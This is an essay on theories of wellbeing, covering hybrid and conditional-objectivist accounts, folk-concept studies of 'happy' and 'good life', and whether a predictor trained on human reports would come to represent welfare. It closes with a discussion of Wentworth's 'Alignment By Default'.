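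Simple pleasures are a problem for perfectionists. A cool drink on a hot day seems good for a person, but it is hard to say which part of human nature it perfects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone could be an excellent example of a human being without doing what is best for them. Perfectionism also makes Henry's case more awkward. He has used his reason to learn a great deal, so perfectionists have a principled explanation of why this benefits him, but he doesn't seem to have benefited.

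### Making the list and finding it out

Objectivists deny that anyone's judgment makes friendship good, but they need judgment to find out whether it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflective judgment is all anyone can rely on here. Hedonists and desire theorists also have to think about cases and decide what seems to matter.

We can use judgment to find out what is good for people even if it is good for them whatever they think, just as a farmer can judge a cow's weight by eye without affecting the weight. But the farmer can check his estimate with scales, whereas nobody can measure welfare without first judging what it consists in. Mistakes about welfare are therefore harder to detect, though we can find some of them by comparing our judgments with one another.

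Fletcher describes how we might test what belongs on the list. To find out whether it should include knowledge, we imagine two people who have the same amount of everything already on it, then give one of them some knowledge. If her life seems better for her than the other person's does for him, this is some evidence that knowledge belongs on the list. To test an item already on it, we give one of them more of that item. If their lives still seem equally good, the item probably doesn't belong. Either test can mislead us. The knowledge might seem good only because it is useful, or because acquiring it was an achievement. We therefore have to imagine someone whose knowledge is not useful and was not an achievement to acquire, and that person looks rather like Henry.

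Subjectivists could use the same tests and arrive at the same list, but Arneson points out that their list would be provisional. If people lost every favorable attitude toward friendship, even under the best conditions for thinking about it, subjectivists would remove it from the list. Objectivists could keep it and say that people could no longer recognize its value, though it is hard to see how anyone could then find out whether they were right.

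To decide whether achievement belongs on the list, an objectivist considers many lives and what many people think about them, so Samantha's opinion of her poem is only a small part of the evidence. According to judgment subjectivism, however, what she would think of the poem under the right conditions determines whether it is good for her.

### When both are required

Parfit noticed that some hedonists reach their view by a kind of subtraction. They imagine someone who is aware of true beauty but doesn't enjoy it or want it to continue, find nothing good in this, and conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. But a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, so enjoying real beauty might be good for us even if neither the awareness nor the enjoyment has any value alone. Woodard gives the general form of such theories:

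$$x \text{ is good for } S \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ engages with } x \text{, and } x \text{ is objectively good}$$

On these theories, the two conditions together also explain why $x$ is good for $S$. If enjoyment and beauty were instead two separate goods, either could benefit someone without the other.

Philosophers who hold such views disagree about what counts as engagement. Shelly Kagan and Robert Adams require enjoyment. Joseph Raz thinks that welfare depends mainly on succeeding in worthwhile goals, and that the success must come through the person's own efforts. The enjoyment needn't come at the same time as the good thing. Adams imagines a woman who swims the English Channel. She is cold, weary and anxious for most of the swim but savors the achievement afterwards, which he counts as enjoying it. The case is less clear if she starts savoring it thirty years later.

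These theories plausibly explain that Henry gains nothing because he doesn't care about what he has learned. Richard Kraut describes a man who spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt, with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks. Suppose he gets no pleasure from this but strongly wants to do it. On these theories, knocking down icicles does him no good because it isn't worth doing.

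The main objection is that one condition alone often seems to be enough. Hooker imagines Ajay, who already has some success in worthwhile goals, discovering a drink he can savor every night before bed. The drink has nothing to do with his goals, but his life seems slightly better for it. Adams could reply that physical pleasure is normally enjoyment of healthy life, which is an excellent thing. Kagan suggests that in sensory pleasure we may be enjoying the goodness of our own bodies. But it is hard to believe that this is why the drink is good for Ajay. These replies also don't cover someone who takes pleasure in counting grains of sand.

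Hooker thinks achievements, too, can benefit people who don't care about them. Woodard points out that hedonists also deny this, and that we don't usually think their denial refutes hedonism. Ajay's drink is the more serious problem, because hardly anyone denies that small pleasures are good for people.

Theories that require both conditions need a way to combine them. Woodard discusses Heathwood's case of rewarding a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis. Suppose that Davis's music has a worth of 10 and our friend would enjoy it at strength 3, while Madonna's has a worth of 2 and our friend would enjoy it at strength 10. If we multiply worth by enjoyment, Davis scores 30 and Madonna 20, so we should send our friend to hear Davis, which seems an odd way to thank someone. Woodard replies that only some hybrid theories have this result.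 For example, if we square the enjoyment before multiplying, Madonna scores 200 and Davis 90. But we can't work out which formula is right just from the idea that welfare is enjoying good things.

### When either is enough

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, drops both requirements:

$$x \text{ is good for } S \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ cares about } x \text{, or } x \text{ has value whatever } S \text{'s attitude, or both}$$

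The person has to care about the thing enough and in the right way. On this theory, the drink can be good for Ajay because he cares about it, and the poem can be good for Samantha because it is a good poem. The theory includes nearly everything that anyone has thought good for people. This breadth is its attraction and its main difficulty. If knowledge has value whatever people's attitudes, Henry benefits from his entomology. The man with the trucks benefits from knocking down icicles, unless he cares about it in the wrong way.

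Wall and Sobel also think that something can benefit a person by being objectively good or by being what the person favors. They call their theory robust because it gives both a large role. Suppose a girl's parents make her play the violin, and she develops her talent and her ear for music. In their view, this can be good for her even if she never comes to like it. In matters of taste, however, they think a person's attitudes alone determine what is better for them. If a man likes two whiskies but greatly prefers one, that one is better for him. They extend this beyond taste to any preference that rests on an accurate picture of its object and doesn't conflict with an objective good, so even the grass-counter gains something from counting grass. If two worthwhile careers are equally good, or nobody can rank them, the person's own preference determines which is better for them. Attitudes could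 therefore determine which option is better for a person in many choices, even if there are objective goods.

Wall and Sobel also argue against requiring people to care about whatever benefits them. A hybrid theorist has to allow that one thing can be better for you than another that you prefer, or objective value could only break ties. This already separates your good from your attitudes to some extent. Wall and Sobel see no reason to accept that separation but still insist that nothing can benefit you unless you care about it. One could reply that having no interest in your own good is worse than having too little. But one would then have to explain why caring slightly about insects, rather than not at all, should make so much more difference than caring slightly more about them.

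Wall and Sobel set a higher standard for a good life as a whole. A life full of knowledge and friendship is not good for someone in constant agony, nor is a life of pleasure spent on the experience machine. Either part can make a life better, but a good life has to be acceptable in both respects.

Woodard describes a theory between the two extremes, on which enjoyment and worth each count for something alone but count for more together. If $e$ is how much a person enjoys something and $g$ is how good it is, one simple version is

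$$w = e + g + k\,e\,g$$

where $k$ is greater than zero. Woodard calls this kind of interaction holism, and thinks it is what makes a theory a hybrid. By his definition, a theory that just added $e$ and $g$ would not be one.

Hybrid theories don't have to include objective goods. Jennifer Hawkins's theory combines a person's informed preferences with how they feel. It gives priority to feelings when severe misery distorts the person's evaluations, and to informed preferences otherwise. This would explain why we discount a severely depressed man's judgment that his life is worthless, though it is still hard to tell which judgments are distorted.

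### Rejecting a good

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* revises Arneson's theory by letting people veto objective goods, but only for some reasons. The paper's worry is political. If people's attitudes to a good have no bearing on whether it benefits them, it becomes harder to explain why a state should not force it on them. Fletcher would reply that a list of goods doesn't tell us what we may do to people. The paper argues that Arneson himself wants to limit such interference, and that he can't explain the limits without giving people's attitudes a larger role. It proposes what it calls conditional objectivism:

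$$x \text{ is good for } S \;\leftrightarrow\; x \text{ is on the list, and } S \text{ would not rationally reject } x$$

People can value a good and want it, value it without particularly wanting it, be indifferent to it, or reject it. Only rejection can stop the good from benefiting them, and only if they would still reject it after correcting any false beliefs, distorted thinking and unexamined prejudices. If a woman knows what married life is like, thinks about it carefully and still finds no value in it for herself, she doesn't benefit from it. Samantha dismisses her poem because of a theory she has never examined, so she does benefit from it.

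This standard is about how people think, not what they conclude. If Samantha studied art for ten years and still held her silly theory, the poem would apparently stop benefiting her. The paper can't exclude the theory just for being silly, because that would require an independent account of which reasons are good, which the paper deliberately avoids.

Conditional objectivism also has strange results for Henry. He is indifferent to what he knows about insects, but indifference doesn't cancel a benefit, so he is better off for having this knowledge if knowledge is on the list. If he later concludes after careful thought that it has no value for him, the benefit disappears, although he has forgotten nothing and feels just as he did before. Felicity, the happily married professor who believes that nothing is good for anyone, could lose the benefit of almost everything in her life. The paper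 treats nihilism as a borderline case, in which it is unclear whether the rejection is rational. Mallory's torture could still be bad for her, because the veto applies only to goods.

### Scoring three lives

A small example shows how much welfare depends on attitudes under the different rules. Suppose each thing in a life has a score $g$ for how good it is objectively and a score $a$ for how much the person cares about it. Each thing that counts toward welfare adds $g + a$. Under the rule that requires both, a thing counts only if $g$ and $a$ are both above zero, while under the rule that requires either, it counts if at least one is above zero.

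Three people are healthy and care about their health, which has $g = 6$ and $a = 6$ for each of them. Henry also knows about insects, and this knowledge has $g = 4$ and $a = 0$ for him. Ines is an entomologist who knows the same facts and loves them, so the knowledge has $g = 4$ and $a = 4$ for her. The third is the man who knocks down icicles, an activity with $g = 0$ and $a = 8$ for him.

| Person | Both required | Either suffices | Either suffices, if they stopped caring about anything | Share of the "either" score that depends on attitudes |
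|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Henry | 12 | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| Icicle man | 12 | 20 | 6 | 70% |

When both are required, all three scores would fall to zero if these people stopped caring about anything, so the share that depends on attitudes is 100 percent for everyone. People could cancel any benefit this way, but they wouldn't have full authority over their own good, because they couldn't create benefits out of worthless things. The icicle man could care twice as much about icicles and his score would stay at 12. If either suffices, people can create such benefits, and caring twice as much would raise his score from 20 to 28, but Henry's indifference couldn't cancel the 4 points he gets for his knowledge.

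Under conditional objectivism, people have only a limited power to cancel the value of what is good for them. If we count only the $g$ scores, Ines and Henry have 10 each and the icicle man has 6. Henry's score would drop to 6 if he rationally rejected his knowledge.

### What a model would have to represent

On a bare list theory, a model of welfare needs the items on the list and their weights. If friendship is on the list, the model has to represent whether two people really are friends, not just whether they call each other friends. It needs people's attitudes only where an item includes one, as friendship includes affection.

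On a hybrid theory that combines objective goods with attitudes, the model also needs the person's attitude to each thing. Henry's welfare depends partly on whether he cares about insects in particular, so knowing that he is generally content isn't enough. On conditional objectivism, the model has to distinguish indifference from rejection and predict whether the person would still reject the good after careful thought.

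Each of these theories sometimes contradicts what people say about their own good:

| Theory | What the person says | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list that includes achievement | Samantha says that her poem adds nothing to her life. | The poem makes her life better. |
| Perfectionism, as Lauinger uses it | A man hears that his friend defended him in his absence, and says that this in itself made his life better. | It didn't benefit him directly, because it exercised none of his capacities. |
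| Both required | The icicle man says that knocking down icicles makes his winters worthwhile. | It does him no good. |
| Either suffices | Henry says that his knowledge of insects does nothing for him. | It benefits him. |
| Wall and Sobel's hybrid | A woman on the experience machine says that her life is excellent. | She benefits from her pleasures, but her life isn't a good one. |
| Conditional objectivism | A woman whose parents taught her that education is wasted on girls says that hers was worthless to her. | It benefited her, if she would abandon that view after examining it. |

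If a hybrid theory is true, a model can still use people's reports as evidence of what they care about. Henry's remark is good evidence that he doesn't care about insects. If both conditions are required, his knowledge does him no good, so he is right about his welfare. The remark is equally good evidence of his attitude if either condition is enough, but then he is wrong about his welfare.

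## Which theory does the ordinary concept of wellbeing fit?

A model trained on human writing would learn about wellbeing mostly from people who have never read a theory of it. They call their friends happy, ask how a cousin is doing, and say at funerals that someone had a good life. The concept they use might fit one theory better than the others, and that theory may not be the one philosophers prefer.

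In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. As Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues report in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, 53 percent accepted an objective list theory of wellbeing, 19 percent a desire theory and 13 percent hedonism. Respondents could accept several theories or none. When asked about Nozick's experience machine, 77 percent said they would not enter it.

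### Richard and Jenny

Bronsteen and colleagues also tested the three theories on the general public. In their first study, 1,253 people recruited online each read one story about Richard, who is a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The stories varied his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted his career, and kept the other two fixed. Readers then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answers were:

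| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Success | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Having wanted the career | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All three made a difference, but unhappiness made the biggest difference. The bottom row is some evidence against the Frustration View, a kind of desire theory which holds that an unmet desire is bad in itself. In the painter's story, the low version of Richard had wanted to be a professional athlete, while the neutral version had no particular ambition. On the Frustration View, the would-be athlete should be worse off, but readers rated the two versions almost the same.

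A life satisfaction theorist could explain the unhappy painter's low rating of 3.9 as easily as a hedonist could. The painter is sad, but he also feels that he never lived up to his promise, so he has a low opinion of his life as well as unpleasant feelings.

In the second study, 1,128 people read about someone who did well by one theory and badly by another. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, enjoys her work and goes bowling with friends, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has become that ballerina but is miserable. Across all the stories, happy people with unmet ambitions scored 5.6 and happy people who had achieved little scored 5.0. Unhappy people scored 3.9 if they were successful and 3.7 if they had the life they wanted.

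This is good evidence that ordinary people give a lot of weight to feelings. It is weaker evidence that they are hedonists, because success and satisfied desires also helped predict the ratings. An objective list theorist can point out that the happy Jenny has friends as well as pleasure. A desire theorist who accepts Heathwood's account of pleasure can say that she wants the pleasant sensations she is having, and so gets much of what she wants every day. Bronsteen and colleagues add that they can't be sure the stories made their characters as unhappy as they made them unsuccessful.

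### Leaving the machine

The philosophers' 77 percent may partly reflect a dislike of change. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing Nozick's story. He asked groups of about 24 students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave. In one version they would wake up in a maximum security prison, in another their real life was more pleasant than the simulated one, and in a third it was about equally pleasant. Students were less willing to leave when he added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known. If contact with reality mattered most to people, this detail should have made little difference.

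De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains such answers by a preference for the status quo and an aversion to risk. But leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the students thought they knew, so some may have wanted to stay out of attachment to those people rather than a general reluctance to change.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove these distractions. He asked what a stranger, Boris, should do, and wrote the story so that neither choice would take Boris away from the life he was used to. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5 percent said that Boris should choose the machine, while only 16 percent of a separate group of 79 people would plug into Nozick's original machine. Removing irrelevant details seems to account for roughly 16 points of this difference,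 and asking about a stranger and removing the influence of the status quo for roughly 12 points each.

Weijers concludes that the improved story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to welfare. That seems right, since responses split almost evenly. But the split would be surprising if nearly everyone's concept of a good life required contact with reality.

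The result is different when people compare two lives instead of deciding whether to choose a machine. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* describes two businessmen whose experiences are equally pleasant, though one is deceived about many important things. People usually prefer the life without deception, but the paper argues that structural problems with the comparison make it an unreliable guide to wellbeing. Admiration may also influence people's preference, as it may with Samantha's poem.

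### "Happy" and "doing well"

The answer may also depend on whether people are asked about "happiness" or "wellbeing". *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an early survey by Dan Haybron about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. People said he was happy but did not have wellbeing.

Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, examined this difference in a series of studies. In two of them, a man is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after learning of the deception. Their ratings depended far more on his state of mind than on his circumstances, whichever term the question used. But the deception affected ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" substantially more than ratings of "happy". For about two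 thirds of participants, it made no difference to whether he was happy.

Two further experiments varied people's feelings and their circumstances separately. Feelings again mattered much more, though circumstances had a sizeable effect. Kneer and Haybron conclude that most people have a purely psychological concept of happiness, along with one or more broader concepts of wellbeing in which happiness is only one element.

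If so, most people would say that the baker whose partner is stealing from the firm is happy, and some would add that the baker isn't doing as well as it seems. The second remark conflicts with hedonism and the bare life satisfaction theory, but it doesn't favor any one of their rivals. The studies of the deceived man also don't show whether people care more about how he feels or what he thinks of his life, because he is both cheerful and satisfied.

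### Can a cruel person be happy?

Psychologists usually count people as happy if they have many pleasant emotions, have few unpleasant ones and are highly satisfied with their lives. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues argue that the ordinary concept also has a moral requirement. In one of their stories, a nurse called Sarah loves her job and feels good almost every day. Some participants read that she gives sick children vitamins, and others that she poisons them.

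The first of their five studies included 294 members of the public and 299 academics, some of them experts on happiness. The analysis excluded participants who didn't accept that the people in the stories felt good and were satisfied. Participants who read one story rated the good people's happiness at 6.3 out of 7 on average and the bad people's at 5.4. Among those who read both versions, and so could see that only the morality differed, the averages were 6.5 and 5.6. The experts on happiness answered much like everyone else.

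Phillips and colleagues tested whether people are simply reluctant to say anything nice about a poisoner. They showed 125 people a short lecture presenting happiness as either good or bad. The negative lecture lowered people's opinion of happiness, but wickedness still reduced their ratings of a person's happiness by as much as it did after the positive one. In another study, of 201 people, a violent white supremacist scored 5.7 for happiness and a shallow liar only 5.2. Dislike doesn't easily explain this, since people judged the supremacist much worse. The result is also hard to square with any simple version of the moral requirement, and the paper suggests that people may be responding partly to a sense of deeper meaning in life.

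A study of 203 people asked some of them whether the person in the story was happy and others whether the person felt good. Immorality lowered the happiness rating from 6.6 to 5.9 but left the rating for feeling good at about 6.6. A final study of 400 people compared immorality with misfortunes such as poverty or a terrible job. Both lowered the ratings when the story said nothing about feelings. When it said that the person felt good and was satisfied, the misfortunes made little difference (6.5 against 6.2), but immorality still made a large one (6.3 against 4.9).

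Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, re-examined the answers of people who had read both versions of a story. Of these, 67 percent had rated the good and the bad person the same, so a minority had produced the whole difference in the averages. The proportion was about 80 percent for the nurse, but only 50 percent for a man who rapes his niece. Participants who rated that man as less happy often explained that he must be sick or deluding himself. They seem to have doubted the story's description of him as content, rather than thought that contentment was not enough for happiness.

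To avoid this problem, Kneer and Haybron wrote stories about people whose own societies approved of their cruelty. One story compares a cheerful slaveholder in the American South with an equally cheerful doctor. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and the bad person as equally happy. When asked directly, about the same proportion said they use "happy" only for a positive state of mind.

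The two teams' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. In the 203-person study, participants accepted that the bad people felt good but still rated them as less happy, which counts against the idea that participants doubted the stories. Kneer and Haybron could answer that someone can feel good most days and still be disturbed underneath. Even if that answer fails, their analysis suggests that morality is part of the concept of happiness for at most a minority of people.

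Immorality matters much more to whether someone has a good life than to whether they are happy or doing well. Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, gave 283 people the slaveholder's story or one of two similar ones. Immorality lowered the ratings for "happy" by 0.36 standard deviations, for "doing well" by 0.43, and for "leads a good life" by 1.02. Only about a quarter of participants let it affect their ratings for "happy" and "doing well". The immoral characters' lives still scored around the middle of the scale for "good life", well above their scores for morality, so the phrase doesn't just mean "morally good life". It seems to cover whatever matters in a life, including welfare and morality.

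Philosophers often use "the good life" as another name for wellbeing, but the phrase can also mean a morally good life. An argument that cruel people cannot flourish because they don't seem to lead good lives may therefore confuse the two meanings.

### Choosing something other than happiness

People's choices provide another test of what they think is good for them. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them greater subjective wellbeing, meaning the happiness or satisfaction they would experience. In one pair, one job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours.

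The two answers usually agreed, and where they differed, they did so systematically. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain what they would choose, even after allowing for how happy they expected to be.

A follow-up, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), examined how people choosing between medical residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train, traded one feature, such as prestige, for another. Expected life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to their actual choices than expected feelings of happiness did, even when the researchers added up those feelings over time.

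One explanation is that people think purpose and control are good for them in themselves, which would fit an objective list or a desire theory. But someone may take a duller job to be near a sick parent even though she thinks it is worse for her, so a choice alone doesn't show which option a person thinks is better for her.

### Other countries

Most participants in these experiments were English speakers recruited online, and many were American. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* asked 2,799 adults in cities in twelve countries, including Brazil, India, Norway and South Africa, to define happiness in their own words. Inner harmony was the most common psychological definition, and family and social relationships were the most common circumstances mentioned. But a short definition rarely shows whether someone who mentions family thinks family life is part of being happy or only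 a cause of it.

In *Happiness around the world*, Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared two questionnaires in 63 countries. One, from the United States, treats happiness as an individual's emotion, while the other, from Japan, emphasizes harmony with other people. Answers to the American questionnaire were more consistent with one another in countries that were more "WEIRD", meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* adds that many societies do not rank happiness among their highest values, and that people in them do not always want as much of it as possible.

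*Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies*, a recent review, finds that both individual and relational goods contribute to wellbeing everywhere, and that cultures differ mainly in emphasis. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that each culture has its own theory of welfare. Cultures may differ more in their words than in their values. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages may have no counterpart to the English phrase "good life".

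### What usage can settle

These studies show how people apply words such as "happy" and, to some extent, which concepts they apply, but they can't show which theory of welfare is true. Most people might call a deceived man happy even though the deception may be bad for him, or they might say he isn't doing well and be mistaken. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* makes the same point about its own findings.

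Ordinary judgments are still evidence. Philosophers test theories against their reactions to cases, and a survey can show whether other people share those reactions. Bronsteen and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if pleasure were decisive for welfare and most people thought it irrelevant. The weight this evidence deserves depends partly on the theory. Someone who accepts the resonance constraint has more reason to consult people than an objectivist who thinks that whole societies can fail to see what is good for them.

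Some philosophers think their reactions deserve more weight because they have practiced thinking about such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the expertise objection. Training might explain why so many philosophers accept objective lists while the public gives so much weight to feelings. But it may also be that people with unusual reactions become philosophers, or that philosophers share the public's reactions and have found reasons to overrule them. Academic training made no detectable difference, at least to judgments about whether bad people are happy.

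Even with perfect agreement about cases, a rating from 1 to 7 wouldn't show why people think happiness is good for Jenny. The theories differ most over how much authority people have over their own good, and these surveys provide almost no evidence about that.

### Several concepts under one word

No single theory fits everything people say. The main findings about three common expressions are:

| Expression | If the person is unknowingly deceived | If the person is cruel but content |
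|---|---|---|
| "Happy" | No change for about two thirds of people | No change for about three quarters |
| "Doing well" | Ratings fall more than for "happy" | No change for about three quarters |
| "Good life" | Ratings fall more than for "happy" | Ratings fall a great deal |

Economists and psychologists add their own technical uses. A model trained on all this text would have training data containing the same words used for different concepts.

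Suppose that two thirds of speakers would rate a deceived man's happiness at 6, because they consider only his state of mind, and the rest would rate it at 3. The average is 5, a rating none of them would give. A model with a single concept of happiness might produce a rating close to that average. It would predict individual remarks better if it represented the man's feelings and his circumstances separately, then inferred from context how much weight a particular speaker gives to each.

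Such a model could use the word "wellbeing" as people do without having a single variable for it. Suppose the baker's feelings rate 8 and the baker's circumstances rate 2. A speaker who considers only feelings would rate the baker's wellbeing 8, while one who gives circumstances a quarter of the weight would rate it $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 2 = 6.5$. The model could produce both answers from the same two variables. A researcher who looked for the model's concept of welfare using sentences about who is "happy" might find only the variable for feelings. Sentences about who "has a good life" might instead lead the researcher to a mixture that includes how the person treats others, which most theories of welfare leave out.

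## Would a learner trained on human reports represent welfare separately?

Suppose researchers train a learner to predict, from descriptions of many thousands of lives, the number from 0 to 10 that each person marked when asked how well their life was going. The learner might do this by working out how well each life is going or what each person would say about it. In most lives the two methods give the same answer, so success wouldn't show which one the learner uses.

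### Six lives

The invented scores below rate six lives by pleasure, how far the person's desires are met, the person's own judgment, and an objective list. The last column is the person's survey answer. The baker and the woman who gave up medicine are from earlier sections.

| Life | Pleasure | Desires met | Life satisfaction | Listed goods | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher with a close family and work she loves | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
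| A bus driver with good friends and a dull job | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A waiter who is in debt and rarely sees his children | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A widower who is ill, lonely and out of work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The baker whose business partner is secretly stealing | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| The woman who no longer wants to be a doctor | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The columns never agree this neatly for real lives, but here a learner that used any one of the five would predict the reports in the first four rows perfectly. So would a learner that averaged the first four columns, although it would give the baker 5.75 and the woman 6.75. Four million more lives like the teacher's and the waiter's wouldn't show whether the learner had a variable for welfare or only one for the predicted report.

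Philosophers use unusual lives like the baker's to argue for desire theories and objective lists, but adding such lives to the training data would teach the learner to ignore what those theories count as welfare. The learner is trained to predict the report, which is 8 for both the baker and the woman. If it relied on listed goods, it would miss by 4 points for the baker and 5 for the woman. If it relied on met desires, it would miss by 5 for the baker. Training would therefore push it away from both. The columns for pleasure and life satisfaction would still fit, as would the report itself.

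### What a separate variable would be good for

A learner could have one variable for the predicted report and another for welfare. Whether training would produce the welfare variable depends on how useful it is for predicting reports.

Welfare, on any of these theories, depends on other facts about a life, such as what the person feels and wants and what their partner is doing. Suppose the learner already represents those facts, $F$, and computes a welfare variable $W$ from them. Then for anything else it might have to predict, $O$,

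$$P(O \mid F, W) = P(O \mid F)$$

A separate variable for welfare can save a learner computation, though it adds no information. The saving matters because no real learner can calculate every prediction from every fact. If a person's sleep, temper and attendance at work all depend on roughly the same combination of facts, the learner can save work by computing that combination once and using it for all three predictions. If only the survey answer depends on the combination, computing it is just a step in predicting that answer. So a learner gains from a separate welfare variable only if the variable helps it predict something besides the report.

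A separate variable for welfare also has to improve predictions more than the predicted report would. Dissatisfied employees are more likely to quit, but a learner could predict this from the dissatisfaction it expects them to report. A separate variable becomes useful when people give the same report and then behave differently. Suppose two patients both rate their pain 7, but one of them winces when she stands up, sleeps badly and asks for stronger painkillers. A variable for pain would help predict all three differences, which the identical reports can't.

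This is an inference about what training favors, not proof of what a particular network contains. Training may leave a network with useless variables or fail to produce useful ones. The argument also depends on what the learner has to predict. Representing pain helps little if the learner is trained only on survey forms, but it helps a great deal if the learner has to predict diaries, novels and medical records.

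### Which theories describe something useful?

Feelings affect whether people carry on with an activity, what they remember of it and how they treat the people around them, even if they report in a survey that everything is fine. A learner predicting behavior would therefore benefit from a variable for how pleasant someone's experience is. It would benefit much less from one for the lifetime total, which is what most hedonists mean by welfare.

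Desires drive behavior too, so the learner needs to represent that the baker wants an honest partner. It also needs to represent the theft if it is to predict the firm's accounts. But on the desire theory, the baker's welfare depends on the mismatch between the two, and the mismatch has no effect on the baker's mood or conduct until the baker finds out. Suppose there is a one in five chance of this happening within a year, and that the discovery would lower the baker's rating from 8 to 3. The best prediction of next year's rating is then

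$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 3 = 7$$

A learner that ignored the theft would predict 8 instead of 7, so representing the mismatch improves the prediction. But the 7 is a forecast of a later report. The desire theorist's score for today is 3, and would be even if there were no chance of discovery.

The bare life satisfaction theory requires less, only a variable for the judgment behind the report. A learner has a use for that variable because the same judgment affects what someone tells a spouse, an employer and a survey with an unusual scale. It is harder to tell whether a learner would represent idealized judgments and desires. People learn things and change their minds, so a good predictor needs some ability to predict what the monk would want after a year in the garden. But no observation could test a prediction of what Railton's fully informed adviser would want.

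An objective list theory has items and weights. A learner can use variables for friendship, health and knowledge, since all of them affect what people do, but it may have no use for the correct weights. Suppose one man has 8 units of friendship and 2 of knowledge, and another has 3 of friendship and 9 of knowledge. They score 18 and 15 if friendship counts double, and 12 and 21 if knowledge does. On a bare list theory, which weighting is correct makes no difference to either man's health, plans or moods. Weights would help a learner predict only what people say about which man is better off, and for that it needs the weights people actually use, whether or not they are correct.

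Hybrid theories have the same problem. A woman who enjoys her work and believes it is worthwhile will probably stay in it longer than one who merely enjoys it. She stays longer because of that belief, so a learner could predict this without representing whether the work is actually worthwhile.

### Perfectionism as a test

So far, the theories that give attitudes more authority also seem to describe things a predictor is more likely to represent. Perfectionism is a good test of this pattern because it is an objectivist theory that identifies welfare with something that has effects.

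Someone predicting the growth of tomato plants would find it useful to represent how healthy each plant is. A plant's health affects its height, its fruit and its chances of surviving a frost, though the plant has no attitudes about any of this. A learner might represent how well a person's capacities are working for the same reason. For Nagel's intelligent man, whom a brain injury leaves as contented as an infant, this variable would fall sharply while the variable for pleasure stayed the same. The perfectionist says that his welfare falls in this way too. Perfectionism is therefore a counterexample to any general claim that predictors have no use for an objective kind of welfare, because a supposed good can be useful for prediction if it has effects, whether or not it involves an attitude.

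The learner's variable might still differ from the perfectionist's, because its weights would depend on what the learner had to predict. If the learner had to predict who recovers from pneumonia or keeps a job, it would give more weight to lung function, memory and self-control than to an understanding of philosophy. The baker's partner might score very well, because he is healthy and clever, plans carefully and stays calm under pressure. A perfectionist who counts honesty among the human excellences would score him lower. Even if the two variables matched perfectly, their success at prediction wouldn't show that functioning well is good for the person who does it.

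A learner might similarly form an overall score for how a life is going. Health makes it easier to work, work brings money and friends, and friends help people through illness. Combining all this into one number might be an efficient way to predict how people would be doing next year. The number would work well for the teacher and the widower, but its value for the baker would depend on which predictions had shaped it.

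A learner might not combine its information even when doing so would be useful. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that advanced AI systems will pool their information, because a planner can't tell in advance which facts will matter, but it acknowledges that the evidence from language models is mixed. Researchers have edited a language model so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they prompted it about the tower, it wrote as though the tower were there, but when they prompted it about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. A model like this could use the theft to predict the firm's accounts but leave it out when assessing the baker's life.

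### Alignment by default

Wentworth considered a closely related question in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay about whether AI systems might pursue human values without much special effort. It begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks that learn only to predict often represent trees with one neuron, or with one direction in the activity of several neurons.

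Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction. He thought human values differed slightly because they are a property of people, much as branching patterns are a property of trees. He still gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple form.

He later said the estimate was about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85 percent. He was much less sure that the values themselves are a natural abstraction. Partners, bread and honesty are inputs, and a learner almost certainly represents them. But a theory of welfare specifies how to combine them, and the revised estimate doesn't cover that.

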